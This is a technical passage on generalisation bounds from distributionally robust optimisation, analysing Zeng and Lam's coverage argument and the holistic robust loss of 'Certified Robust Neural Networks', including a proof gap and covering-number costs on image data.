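The bounds in the previous section all depend on the class of models, measured by the number of weights or by limits on their norms. Another approach instead measures how far the training data lie from the true distribution $P$. It starts from the containment argument in the first section: if an ambiguity set built from the data contains $P$, the robust training loss is at least the true loss for every model, however large.

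### A classifier that memorises its training points

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, gives an example of how the ordinary training loss can fail. The input $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the correct label is $-1$ below 0.5 and $+1$ from 0.5 upwards. A classifier stores the training examples, returns the stored label for any training input, and predicts $+1$ for every other input. Its training error is zero, but new inputs almost never match stored ones, so its true error is 50%.

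Suppose the classifier instead predicts the wrong label on every input it has not stored. Its training error is still zero, but its true error is 100%. A class that contains all functions contains such a classifier for every sample, so a uniform bound $L(f)\le\hat L_n(f)+B$ needs $B\ge1$, however many examples there are. The article also restates a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that minimising the training loss reliably finds the best model, in the limit of large $n$, if and only if the gap tends to zero uniformly over the class. A learner that uses only the ordinary training loss must therefore restrict the class.

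If an attacker may move each training input by some tiny $\varepsilon$, this classifier's adversarial training loss is 100%, the same as its true error, because it is wrong right next to every training input. A $W_1$ ball of any positive radius gives the same result, because it allows the same tiny shifts. Over a ball $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_n)\le r$, the worst-case loss is still zero, because the ball only reweights the training points and the classifier is right on all of them. When $P$ is continuous, Zeng and Lam suggest centring such balls on a smoothed version of the data, which adds an approximation error.

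Besides covering the neighbourhoods of the training inputs, an ambiguity set must allow for wrong proportions in the sample, as the set in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* does. For example, the original classifier predicts $+1$ on new inputs, so it errs on all those below 0.5. If only 40 of 100 training inputs fall there, a tiny $\varepsilon$ exposes errors next to those 40 inputs and nowhere else. The adversarial training loss is then 40%, while the true error is 50%.

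### The coverage argument

Let $\mathcal U$ be an ambiguity set computed from the sample. Whether $\mathcal U$ contains $P$ depends on the data and on $P$, but not on any model, so the containment argument gives

$$\Pr\big(L(f)\le L_{\mathcal U}(f)\ \text{ for all } f\big)\ \ge\ \Pr(P\in\mathcal U).$$

The union bound for a finite class added up one failure probability per model. Here only one event can fail, and "for all $f$" includes architectures not yet invented.

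Zeng and Lam describe this as treating $\mathcal U$ as a confidence region for $P$. The radius is hard to choose. Wang and Wang point out in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) that a small ball may not contain $P$, while a very large one gives a bound too conservative to use. If $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution on the data space, including those with wrong labels, then $L_{\mathcal U}(f)=1$ for every classifier.

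The argument also does not bound the generalisation gap by a single number. It gives

$$L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\le L_{\mathcal U}(f)-\hat L_n(f),$$

and the right-hand side depends on $f$. For a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$, it is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which can be enormous for a network. Anyone who wants one limit on the gap for all networks has to use the steepest loss in the class, and the class is back. Zeng and Lam make a similar point about an earlier MMD bound by Staib and Jegelka, which contains the largest kernel norm of any loss in the class. The guarantee that needs no such limit is the one in terms of the robust training loss of the network in hand. Even this requires the full supremum over $\mathcal U$, or an upper bound on it: an attack that misses the worst distribution produces too small a number.

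### The loss of the robust solution

Coverage also helps to answer another question: how good is the model that minimises the robust loss? Let $\hat f$ be that model, and let $f^*$ minimise the true loss over the class. The difference $L(\hat f)-L(f^*)$ is the excess loss. Zeng and Lam split it as

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\big[L(\hat f)-L_{\mathcal U}(\hat f)\big]+\big[L_{\mathcal U}(\hat f)-L_{\mathcal U}(f^*)\big]+\big[L_{\mathcal U}(f^*)-L(f^*)\big].$$

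This is the split from the first section with the robust training loss in place of the ordinary one. The first bracket, which caused the difficulty there, is now at most zero whenever $\mathcal U$ contains $P$. The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat f$ minimises the robust loss. What remains concerns only $f^*$, which does not depend on the sample. For any $\epsilon>0$, therefore,

$$\Pr\big(L(\hat f)-L(f^*)>\epsilon\big)\le\Pr(P\notin\mathcal U)+\Pr\big(L_{\mathcal U}(f^*)-L(f^*)>\epsilon\,\big|\,P\in\mathcal U\big).$$

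Two model classes with the same best model get the same bound, even if the models in one have ten weights and those in the other have a billion. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the robust loss, which is not guaranteed for a deep network. If training stops within $\tau$ of the minimum, the middle bracket is at most $\tau$, and the bound on the excess loss grows by $\tau$.

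To apply the theorem, one needs a ball that is large enough to contain $P$ but small enough to keep $L_{\mathcal U}(f^*)$ near $L(f^*)$.

### Kernel distances

Zeng and Lam get their best rate with MMD. Let $k$ be the kernel and $\mathcal H$ the space of functions that it generates. Let $K$ be an upper limit on $\sqrt{k(z,z)}$, and $M$ a limit on the norm in $\mathcal H$ of the best model's loss, seen as a function of the data point $z$. They use an MMD ball around $P_n$ with radius

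$$r=\frac{K}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)$$

and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)\le\frac{2KM}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right).$$

With $K=M=1$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.07. It contains neither the number of weights nor the number of input coordinates.

The kernel turns each distribution $Q$ into a vector $\mu_Q$ in $\mathcal H$, the average of the vectors $k(z,\cdot)$ under $Q$, and MMD is the distance between two such vectors. Since $\mu_{P_n}$ is an average of $n$ independent vectors of length at most $K$, it usually lies within about $K/\sqrt n$ of $\mu_P$. The data dimension drops out for the same reason as in the bound for linear predictors, where the cross terms averaged to zero. This takes care of containment. The expected loss of $f^*$ under $Q$ is the inner product of its loss function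 with $\mu_Q$, so

$$L_{\mathcal U}(f^*)-L(f^*)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\big\langle \ell(f^*,\cdot),\,\mu_Q-\mu_P\big\rangle\le M\cdot 2r,$$

because $Q$ and $P$ both lie within $r$ of $P_n$.

The weakness of this approach is its dependence on $M$. A function of norm $M$ never exceeds $KM$, so with $K=1$, a loss that reaches 1 anywhere has $M\ge1$. The example above therefore uses the smallest possible value for such a loss. Many losses have no finite $M$ because they lie outside $\mathcal H$. Zeng and Lam point out that the space of the Gaussian kernel, a standard choice, contains no nonzero polynomial on any region with an interior, and hence no nonzero constant. The space also excludes losses that count mistakes, because they jump at the decision boundary and every function in the space is smooth.

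Zeng and Lam extend the result to some of these cases by approximating the best model's loss with a function of norm at most $R$ in $\mathcal H$. For the Gaussian kernel, data in the unit cube and a sufficiently smooth loss, the excess loss is then at most

$$2\inf_{R\ge1}\left\{C(\log R)^{-d/16}+\frac{R}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)\right\},$$

where $C$ depends on the loss, the dimension and the width of the kernel. The approximation improves very slowly as $R$ grows, so the best choice of $R$ gives a rate of only about $(\log n)^{-d/16}$. In five dimensions, going from 10,000 examples to 100 million reduces a quantity of this order by about a fifth. (The rate looks better in higher dimensions only because the smoothness assumption becomes stronger there.) Zeng and Lam blame the general approximation theorem for this, and expect faster rates for losses with more structure.

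### A simulation with a perfect model

Zeng and Lam tried the MMD method on simulated data with the loss

$$\ell(\theta,z)=\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+z^\top(\theta-v),$$

where the learner chooses $\theta$ and knows $v$ in advance. The data $z$ are uniform on $[-B,B]^5$, with $B$ equal to 1, 10 or 100. They averaged 500 trials, and chose the radius with the best result from a grid between 0.01 and 1. With $B=100$ and 200 examples, the robust solution had an excess loss below $10^{-20}$, while minimising the ordinary training loss left an excess loss of the order of 10.

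This set-up is about as favourable to the robust method as possible. At $\theta=v$ the loss is zero for every $z$, so the best model has the same loss under every distribution, and $L_{\mathcal U}(f^*)-L(f^*)$ is zero for any ambiguity set. The theorem then predicts an excess loss of zero as soon as the ball contains $P$. Zeng and Lam confirmed this with $B=1$ and 50 examples. The excess loss dropped steeply as the radius grew and stayed near $10^{-19}$ for every radius from 0.5 to 1, whereas in an ordinary problem too large a radius eventually increases the excess loss.

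The learner needs no data here. The worst case over all distributions on the cube is $\frac12\|\theta-v\|^2+B\|\theta-v\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, and its minimum is at $\theta=v$. Ordinary training does badly because it fits the sample average of $z$, which is pure noise. Zeng and Lam offer the simulation as a check on the theorem, not as advice on choosing a radius. It works as a check because bounds that increase with the radius cannot explain the flat stretch.

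In image classification, if the ambiguity set can change labels, no classifier has a constant loss over the data space when the loss counts mistakes. Any classifier is right about an image under one label and wrong under the others.

### Where the uniform bound went

Zeng and Lam acknowledge that their argument still contains a uniform bound, hidden in the distance. By definition,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,P_n)=\sup_{\|h\|_{\mathcal H}\le1}\big(\mathbb E_P[h]-\mathbb E_{P_n}[h]\big).$$

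This is the worst gap over a class of functions, as in the first section, but the class is now the unit ball of the kernel space instead of the networks' losses. The final bound amounts to a uniform bound over all functions of norm at most $M$. This helps if the networks are more complicated than the ball of radius $M$. If all their losses lie well inside that ball, a uniform bound over the losses is smaller, and ordinary training has the better guarantee.

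The bound also still depends on the class through $f^*$. A richer class may have a different best model, whose loss may have a larger norm. Zeng and Lam therefore claim to have reduced the dependence to a minimum, not removed it.

The same reasoning explains the result for $W_1$. This distance is the largest gap between the true and training averages of any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. In high dimensions that class is so large that uniform convergence over it is very slow. If the tails of $P$ are light enough, which holds for any bounded data, Zeng and Lam show that with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for large enough $n$,

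$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)\le2\,\mathrm{Lip}\big(\ell(f^*,\cdot)\big)\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max\{d,2\}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails. Only the best model's Lipschitz constant appears, but in three or more dimensions the rate is $n^{-1/d}$.

### How slowly the data approach the truth in Wasserstein distance

The radius comes from a theorem of Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For bounded data in three or more dimensions and $r\le1$, it gives

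$$\Pr\big(W_1(P_n,P)\ge r\big)\le C e^{-c\,n r^d}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $r$ produces the rate in Zeng and Lam's bound. (In two dimensions the theorem has an additional logarithm, which their bound leaves out.)

Fournier (2022) worked out explicit constants in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*. The table uses them for data in a unit cube, with the distance between two points defined as their largest difference in any coordinate.

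| Data dimension $d$ | Bound on the average $W_1(P_n,P)$ at $n=50{,}000$ | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 590 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 51,000 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 4 million |
| 9 | 0.55 | $2\times10^{11}$ |
| 100 | 1.8 | about $10^{130}$ |
| 500 | 2.0 | about $10^{650}$ |

No two points in the cube are more than 1 apart, so the bounds for 100 and 500 dimensions are vacuous at this sample size. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.996, and halving it would take roughly $10^{925}$ times as many images.

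Better proofs cannot fix this for data that spread evenly over the cube. Fournier and Guillin show why by dividing the cube into about $n$ small cubes, each with sides of order $n^{-1/d}$. A constant fraction of these small cubes will contain no training point. A fixed fraction of the mass in each empty cube must then travel a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ to reach the nearest training point.

The points within $\rho$ of any of $n$ training points fill at most a fraction $n(2\rho)^d$ of the unit cube's volume. For CIFAR-10, with $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, that fraction is below 0.1% at $\rho=0.497$, so nearly all of the mass must travel further than 0.497. A single point at the centre of the cube is within 0.5 of every point in it, so the other 49,999 points barely reduce the distance, even when placed with full knowledge of $P$.

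Such a radius makes the guarantee useless. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every training image the same uniform grey. A classifier gives identical images the same label, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so the robust training loss is at least 90% for every network.

Real photographs do not fill the cube evenly. Weed and Bach (2017) show in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures in Wasserstein distance* that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be far below the number of coordinates. They also show that convergence can be much faster at small sample sizes than in the limit if the data look low-dimensional at a coarse scale. If images had an intrinsic dimension of 20, $n^{-1/d}$ would fall to 0.58 for 50,000 examples, before any constants. This is an improvement, but the radius is still far too large for a useful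 bound.

Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, build ambiguity sets that shrink faster when the data split into independent low-dimensional parts. Images do not split up in this way because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent. The $1/\sqrt n$ radii in the first section avoid the problem because the ball need not contain $P$.

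### Data from a new source

The coverage argument does not require that the training and test data have the same distribution. If the test data come from $P'$, the ambiguity set has to contain $P'$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. For MMD, Zeng and Lam enlarge the radius by the distance between the old and new distributions. The excess loss under $P'$ is then at most

$$2M\left\{\mathrm{MMD}(P,P')+\frac{K}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)\right\},$$

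where $M$ now refers to the model that is best under $P'$. With $K=M=1$, 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and a shift of 0.1, this comes to 0.27. The standard analysis of ordinary training multiplies the shift by the largest norm of any loss in the class, so the advantage of the robust method can grow with the shift. The catch is that the learner needs an upper limit on the shift in order to set the radius, and has no examples from $P'$ to estimate it with.

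### Finite data spaces

Zeng and Lam's remaining case is a $\chi^2$ ball on a data space with $m$ possible points. Their version of the divergence is $\sum_i(q_i-\hat p_i)^2/q_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability of point $i$ under $Q$ and $\hat p_i$ is its share of the training examples. It divides by the probabilities under $Q$ instead of those under $P_n$, which reverses the order used in the first section. When $Q=P$, $n$ times this sum is Pearson's test statistic, which for large $n$ has approximately a $\chi^2$ distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. Zeng and Lam use this distribution to determine how large the ball must be.

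If the best model's loss is at most 1, its excess-loss bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+2\log(4/\delta)+2\sqrt{m\log(4/\delta)}}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. It resembles the parameter-counting bound $\sqrt{p/n}$, with the number of possible data points in place of the number of weights.

The theorem applies only when $n\ge10^6m^2/(p_{\min}^3\delta^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest point. For a fair coin and $\delta=0.05$, this requires at least 12.8 billion tosses. The number is this large mostly because the proof uses a crude estimate of how closely Pearson's statistic follows its limiting distribution, so a better proof could presumably require far fewer tosses.

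The factor $m$ is harder to avoid. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates with 256 brightness levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. Counting them separately is far worse than counting the weights of any network, so a useful bound of this type has to group similar images together.

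## The holistic robust loss: a guarantee that ignores the number of weights

One way to group similar data points is to let every training point move a little. A bound can then depend on the number of small balls needed to cover the data space instead of the number of possible images. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* proves a guarantee of this kind for the holistic robust (HR) loss.

*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) introduced this loss to guard against three causes of overfitting together: a finite sample, small errors in every measurement, and a few records that are entirely wrong. Earlier robust losses usually dealt with only one of these.

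### Building the ambiguity set

Let $P$ be the distribution of clean examples, which are input–label pairs in a compact space $\mathcal Z$. The clean sample is $n$ independent draws from $P$. A poisoner replaces up to a fraction $\alpha$ of them with arbitrary points of $\mathcal Z$, such as images with the wrong label. The learner receives the resulting sample, whose empirical distribution is $P_n$. At test time an attacker shifts each new example by a vector from a set $\mathcal N$, which usually allows small changes to the input and none to the label.

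The construction first handles corruption. Let $\mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(P_n,Q')$ be the smallest fraction of mass that a transport plan from $P_n$ to $Q'$ can move by a vector outside $\mathcal N$. The ball $\mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(P_n,Q')\le\alpha$ contains every distribution obtained by shifting the training points within $\mathcal N$ and moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the mass anywhere. If $\mathcal N$ consists of all shifts of length up to $\alpha$, this is the Lévy–Prokhorov ball from the first section. The general ball becomes a $W_\infty$ ball when $\alpha=0$, and a total variation ball when $\mathcal N$ contains only the zero shift.

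The second step allows for sampling error by drawing a KL ball of radius $r$ around every $Q'$ in the first ball. The ambiguity set and the loss are

$$\mathcal U=\{Q:\ \mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(P_n,Q')\le\alpha\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{KL}(Q',Q)\le r\ \text{for some } Q'\},\qquad L_{\mathrm{HR}}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(f,z)].$$

With $\alpha=r=0$ this is the ordinary adversarial training loss.

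For a loss that counts mistakes, one can work out the supremum by hand. Let $e$ be the adversarial training error of $f$, and suppose that $f$ is wrong somewhere in $\mathcal Z$. The worst $Q'$ takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the mass from points that $f$ gets right and puts it on a point that $f$ gets wrong, so the error rises to $e+\alpha$. The worst $Q$ then increases the weight of the mistakes as far as the KL ball allows. Writing $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$,

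$$L_{\mathrm{HR}}(f)=\max\{p:\ \mathrm{kl}(\min(1,e+\alpha),\,p)\le r\}.$$

With $e=5\%$, $\alpha=2\%$ and $r=0.01$, the first step raises the error from 5% to 7%, and the second raises it to 11.2%. Chernoff's bound for a single model fixed in advance has the same form as the second step, with the ordinary training error in place of $e+\alpha$ and $r=\log(1/\beta)/n$ for a failure probability of $\beta$. The HR guarantee covers all models at once by using a larger $r$.

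The holistic robust loss discards the examples with the *lowest* loss and adds weight to those with the highest, whereas classical robust statistics tries to identify outliers and reduce their influence. Bennouna and Van Parys point out that identifying outliers requires an assumption about the clean distribution, such as normality or bounded variance, and they make no such assumption.

### Why the KL ball is not enough

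Even if the data are clean, the first ball is needed when $P$ is continuous. Such a $P$ gives zero probability to every training point, so it lies outside the KL ball whatever the sample, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes, and increasing the radius does not bring it inside.

For one fixed model with a continuous loss, the KL-robust loss still gives a guarantee despite missing $P$, up to factors that grow slowly with $n$. The guarantee can fail when it has to hold for all models at once. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a counterexample with a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1. The data $z$ are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the loss is $w^2\sin(z/w)$, so by symmetry the true loss is zero for every $w$. With probability 1, some value of $w$ puts all the training points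 close to troughs of the sine wave, where the loss is about $-w^2$. An adversary limited to a KL divergence of at most $r$ can move at most $1-e^{-r}$ of the mass to a crest, where the loss is about $w^2$. The robust loss is then about $w^2(1-2e^{-r})$, which is negative for $r<\log2$, so it is below the true loss. For larger $r$, Liu and colleagues use a wave with deeper troughs.

The wave in this example oscillates so fast that every training point has a crest very near it. If the points may move even a small distance, the robust loss rises to its maximum, $w^2$, and the failure disappears.

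A histogram argument shows why a little movement is enough in general. We divide $\mathcal Z$ into $k$ cells, each so small that any two points in it are at most $\delta$ apart. (From here on, $\delta$ is a distance, not the failure probability of the earlier sections.) We then compare the share of the clean sample in each cell with the cell's probability under $P$. Both are distributions on a finite set, so by Sanov's theorem the KL divergence between them exceeds $r$ with probability at most $(n+1)^k e^{-rn}$. Next, we spread out the sample's mass inside each cell in the same proportions as $P$, which moves no mass further than $\delta$. The resulting distribution $Q'$ differs from $P$ only in the weights of the cells, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q',P)$ equals the divergence between the two histograms. So with probability at least $1-(n+1)^k e^{-rn}$, $P$ can be reached from the sample by a move of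 at most $\delta$ followed by a KL step of at most $r$.

### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 of *Certified Robust Neural Networks* assumes a bounded loss and independent clean examples from a distribution on a compact $\mathcal Z$. The poisoner must change strictly less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data, with $\alpha>0$, and the test-time attack must stay within a compact subset of the interior of $\mathcal N$. Then

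$$\Pr\big(L_{\mathrm{test}}(f)\le L_{\mathrm{HR}}(f)\ \text{ for all } f\big)\ \ge\ 1-e^{-rn+O(1)},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{test}}(f)$ is the expected loss on attacked test data.

The finite-sample version, Theorem C.4, spells out the $O(1)$. Let $\alpha'$ be the fraction that the poisoner really changes and $\mathcal N'$ the set of shifts that the attacker really uses. Suppose that $\alpha'+\delta\le\alpha$ for some $\delta>0$, and that $\mathcal N$ contains every shift in $\mathcal N'$ followed by any further move of length up to $\delta$. Then for every $n\ge1$,

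$$\Pr\big(L_{\mathrm{test}}(f)\le L_{\mathrm{HR}}(f)\ \text{ for all } f\big)\ \ge\ 1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\mathcal Z,\delta)}e^{-rn}.$$

Here $m(\mathcal Z,\delta)$ is the covering number of the data space, for balls of radius $\delta$ with centres in $\mathcal Z$. For 95% confidence one therefore needs

$$rn\ \ge\ m(\mathcal Z,\delta)\log(4/\delta)+\log20 .$$

The safety margin $\delta$ is the amount by which the protection in the loss exceeds the real corruption, and the user does not choose it directly. Even without corruption, $\alpha$ must be at least $\delta$ and $\mathcal N$ must contain all shifts up to $\delta$. The theorem needs this margin to cover continuous distributions.

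### How the proof works

The proof of Theorem C.4 connects the learner's data to the test distribution in three steps. First, undoing the poisoning recovers the clean sample by changing at most a fraction $\alpha'$ of the received data. Second, with high probability, we can get from the clean sample to $P$ by a move in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius $\delta$ followed by a KL step of at most $r$. Third, the attacker's shifts, all in $\mathcal N'$, lead from $P$ to the test distribution.

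The chain so far has four steps (poisoning, a small move, a KL step and the attack), but the HR set has only two. Lemma C.1 merges consecutive transport steps. If one plan moves all but a fraction $\alpha_1$ of the mass by vectors in $\mathcal N_1$, and the next moves all but $\alpha_2$ by vectors in $\mathcal N_2$, then together they move all but $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ by the sum of a vector in $\mathcal N_1$ and a vector in $\mathcal N_2$. Poisoning and the small move therefore become one step with fraction $\alpha'+\delta$.

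The attack still comes after the KL step, and it has to come before it. Lemma C.3 shows that the order does not change the worst-case loss, although the two orders produce different sets of distributions. In either order, the adversary does best by shifting each training point to its worst allowed position and reweighting the results. Any new mass goes to the worst point of $\mathcal Z$, which needs no shift. Once the attack is moved before the KL step, Lemma C.1 merges it with the earlier transport steps, and the whole chain fits inside $\mathcal U$. Bennouna and Van Parys did not need to swap the steps, because in their setting the small errors affect the training data instead of the test data.

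Only the sampling step is random, and it involves no model, so the guarantee covers all models at once. The poisoner may see the whole clean sample before deciding what to replace. The attacker may act after the network is trained, so the theorem also bounds the true adversarial loss over $\mathcal N'$.

### Where the factor comes from

Lemma C.2 deals with the sampling step, using two exercises from Dembo and Zeitouni's textbook on large deviations. Let $A$ be the set of empirical distributions that a small move and a KL step of at most $r$ cannot connect to $P$. Every distribution within $\delta$ of $A$ then has a KL divergence of more than $r$ from $P$. The proof covers $A$ with Lévy–Prokhorov balls of radius $\delta$. These balls are convex, and the chance that an empirical distribution lands in a convex ball is at most $e^{-n\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest KL divergence from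 $P$ in the ball. Here $\kappa$ is at least $r$, so the chance that the empirical distribution lands in $A$ is at most the number of balls times $e^{-rn}$.

This is the union bound used for a finite class of models in the first section, applied to groups of distributions instead of models. To count the groups, we cover $\mathcal Z$ with $m$ balls of radius $\delta$ and move the mass of each distribution to the centres of the balls. Each distribution becomes a list of $m$ proportions. We can round these to a grid while changing at most a fraction $\delta$ of the mass, and $(4/\delta)^m$ rounded lists are enough.

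This proof has a gap. The appendix requires the centre of each Lévy–Prokhorov ball to lie in $A$, so that the ball stays within $\delta$ of $A$, but still uses $(4/\delta)^m$ as an upper bound on the number of balls. That bound can fail for an arbitrary set of distributions. For example, on the cube $[0,1]^3$ with $\delta=0.1$ and the maximum norm, the bound is $40^{125}$, or about $10^{200}$. But a volume calculation shows that there are at least $2.5^{999}$, or about $10^{397}$, distributions on a grid of 1,000 points with spacing $1/9$, no two of them within 0.1 of each other. If $A$ consists of these distributions, it needs a separate ball for each one.

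The proof uses a particular set $A$, so the theorem may well be true as stated. A safe repair is to use balls of radius $\delta/2$ with centres anywhere. Any such ball that intersects $A$ stays within $\delta$ of it, and the factor becomes $(8/\delta)^{m(\mathcal Z,\delta/2)}$. Liu and colleagues state the same factor for clean data.

### The price on a cube

Suppose the whole data space is the cube $[0,1]^d$, with the label as one of the coordinates, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. A ball of radius 0.1 is then a cube with sides of 0.2. Five of them fit along each axis, so $m=5^d$.

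In two dimensions $m$ is 25, and 95% confidence requires $rn\ge25\log40+\log20\approx95.2$. With 10,000 examples, $r$ must therefore be at least about 0.0095. In ten dimensions $m$ is 9,765,625, and $rn$ must exceed about 36 million. For 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, $m$ is about $10^{2147}$, and having ten classes makes it ten times larger.

The margin also limits how low the certified error can be. With $\delta=0.1$, the loss must use $\alpha\ge0.1$ even if the data are clean, so the certified error is above 10% even for a network with no adversarial training errors. The table gives the lowest error that the theorem can certify with 95% confidence from 10,000 clean examples. It assumes a loss that counts mistakes and a network that gets every training point right under every shift within $\mathcal N$.

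| Coordinates $d$ | $r$ with the factor as stated | Lowest certified error | $r$ with the repaired factor | Lowest certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0021 | 12% | 0.0047 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 15% | 0.044 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.046 | 21% | 0.44 | 54% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 80% | 44 | 100% |
| 10 | 3,600 | 100% | 4.4 million | 100% |
| 3,072 | about $10^{2144}$ | 100% | about $10^{3069}$ | 100% |

A smaller margin $\delta$ requires less slack in $\alpha$ but raises $m$. In two dimensions the best compromise is a $\delta$ of about 0.07, which reduces the certified error (with the factor as stated) from 14.6% to 13.4%. The histogram argument never moves mass further than $\delta$, so it needs no slack in $\alpha$ and also covers $\alpha=0$, which Theorem C.4 does not. With 100 cells of side 0.1, it requires $r=0.092$ and certifies a lower error of 8.8%. However, $(n+1)^k$ grows with the sample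 size, though the exponential eventually outweighs it.

No choice of margin makes the bound useful for images. If $\delta$ is below 0.5, no ball can contain two corners of the cube, so covering the cube takes at least $2^{3072}\approx10^{925}$ balls. If $\delta$ is 0.5 or more, the attacker in the loss can turn every training image grey, and the bound fails in the same way as the Wasserstein-ball bound in the previous section.

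The theorem requires a cover of only the points that can occur under $P$, and photographs may occupy a small part of the cube. Even so, to get $r$ down to 0.1 with 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.1$, the data would have to fit into about 1,350 balls. At five balls per direction, that many balls can cover only between four and five dimensions.

### Mass on the worst possible point

A large $r$ is so damaging because the KL ball always lets the adversary add a point that is not in the data. Start from any $Q'$, let $z^*$ be the point of $\mathcal Z$ where $f$ has its greatest loss, and mix the two:

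$$Q=e^{-r}Q'+(1-e^{-r})\,\delta_{z^*},$$

where $\delta_{z^*}$ puts all its mass on $z^*$. Wherever $Q'$ has mass, $Q$ has at least $e^{-r}$ times as much, so the logarithm of the density ratio is at most $r$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q',Q)\le r$. The mixture is therefore in the ambiguity set. Choosing the $Q'$ that produces the adversarial training loss $\hat L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$ gives

$$L_{\mathrm{HR}}(f)\ \ge\ e^{-r}\hat L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)+(1-e^{-r})\max_{z\in\mathcal Z}\ell(f,z).$$

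The adversary can put at most $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability mass on a point outside the data. If $Q$ gives the training points the probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$, the constraint $\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)\le r$ forces their geometric mean to be at least $e^{-r}/n$. Their arithmetic mean is at least as large, so their total is at least $e^{-r}$.

For a classifier the maximum is usually 1, because $\mathcal Z$ normally contains an image-label pair that the classifier gets wrong. The HR loss is then at least $1-e^{-r}$ for every network, however well it fits the data. This lower bound is about 1% for $r=0.01$, 10% for $r=0.1$ and 50% for $r=0.69$. In the ten-dimensional example $r$ is about 3,600, so the lower bound is within $10^{-1500}$ of 100%.

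The cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct label, makes the bound even looser. If a network gives some possible label a probability of one in a million, its worst loss is at least 13.8. With $r=0.1$, this one point adds at least 1.3 to the bound.

### What the constant hides

The $O(1)$ in Theorem 4.1 is constant only with respect to $n$. It equals $m(\mathcal Z,\delta)\log(4/\delta)$, which is 92 in the two-dimensional example and 36 million in the ten-dimensional one. In two dimensions, the covering number accounts for 97% of the required $rn$ and the confidence level for 3%.

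The constant also depends on how closely the user's settings match the real corruption. Suppose a poisoner changes 4.9% of the data and the user sets $\alpha$ to 5%. This satisfies the conditions of Theorem 4.1, but $\delta$ can be at most 0.001. Even in two dimensions, covering the square then takes 250,000 balls, and $rn$ must exceed two million.

For a fixed $r$, the probability of failure falls exponentially as the sample grows, but the lower bound on the classifier's HR loss stays at $1-e^{-r}$. If the confidence level and margin are fixed instead, $r$ can shrink like $1/n$, but the slack in $\alpha$ and $\mathcal N$ remains unless the user also reduces $\delta$, which raises the covering number.

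### In what sense the bound is tight

Theorem C.5 shows that no smaller loss has the same exponential guarantee. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $r$ are positive, that the loss is continuous in the data, and that $\mathcal N$ is the closure of its interior, with zero inside. If another loss is lower than the HR loss for even one model and one data set, then for some distribution, poisoner and attacker, it underestimates the test loss with a probability that falls more slowly than $e^{-rn}$.

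The proof builds the counterexample from the data set on which the rival is lower. The HR loss of that data set comes from a pair of distributions $Q'$ and $Q$. The proof leaves out the attacker's shifts and takes $Q$ as the true distribution. A clean sample from $Q$ will occasionally look exactly like $Q'$. By a standard large-deviations result, the probability of this is above $e^{-r'n}$ divided by a polynomial in $n$, for some $r'$ slightly smaller than $r$. When it happens, the poisoner can recreate the original data set by changing a few examples. The rival then takes its low value, while the attacker's shifts raise the test loss almost to the HR loss, which is higher than the rival.

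This determines the best possible exponent, but not the factor in front of it. At 95% confidence in two dimensions, the factor accounts for nearly all of $r$, so the theorem does not rule out a much smaller bound in practice. The guarantee must also hold for all distributions on $\mathcal Z$, including the artificial one in the proof, which is supported on finitely many points. A method that assumed more about the data could do better.

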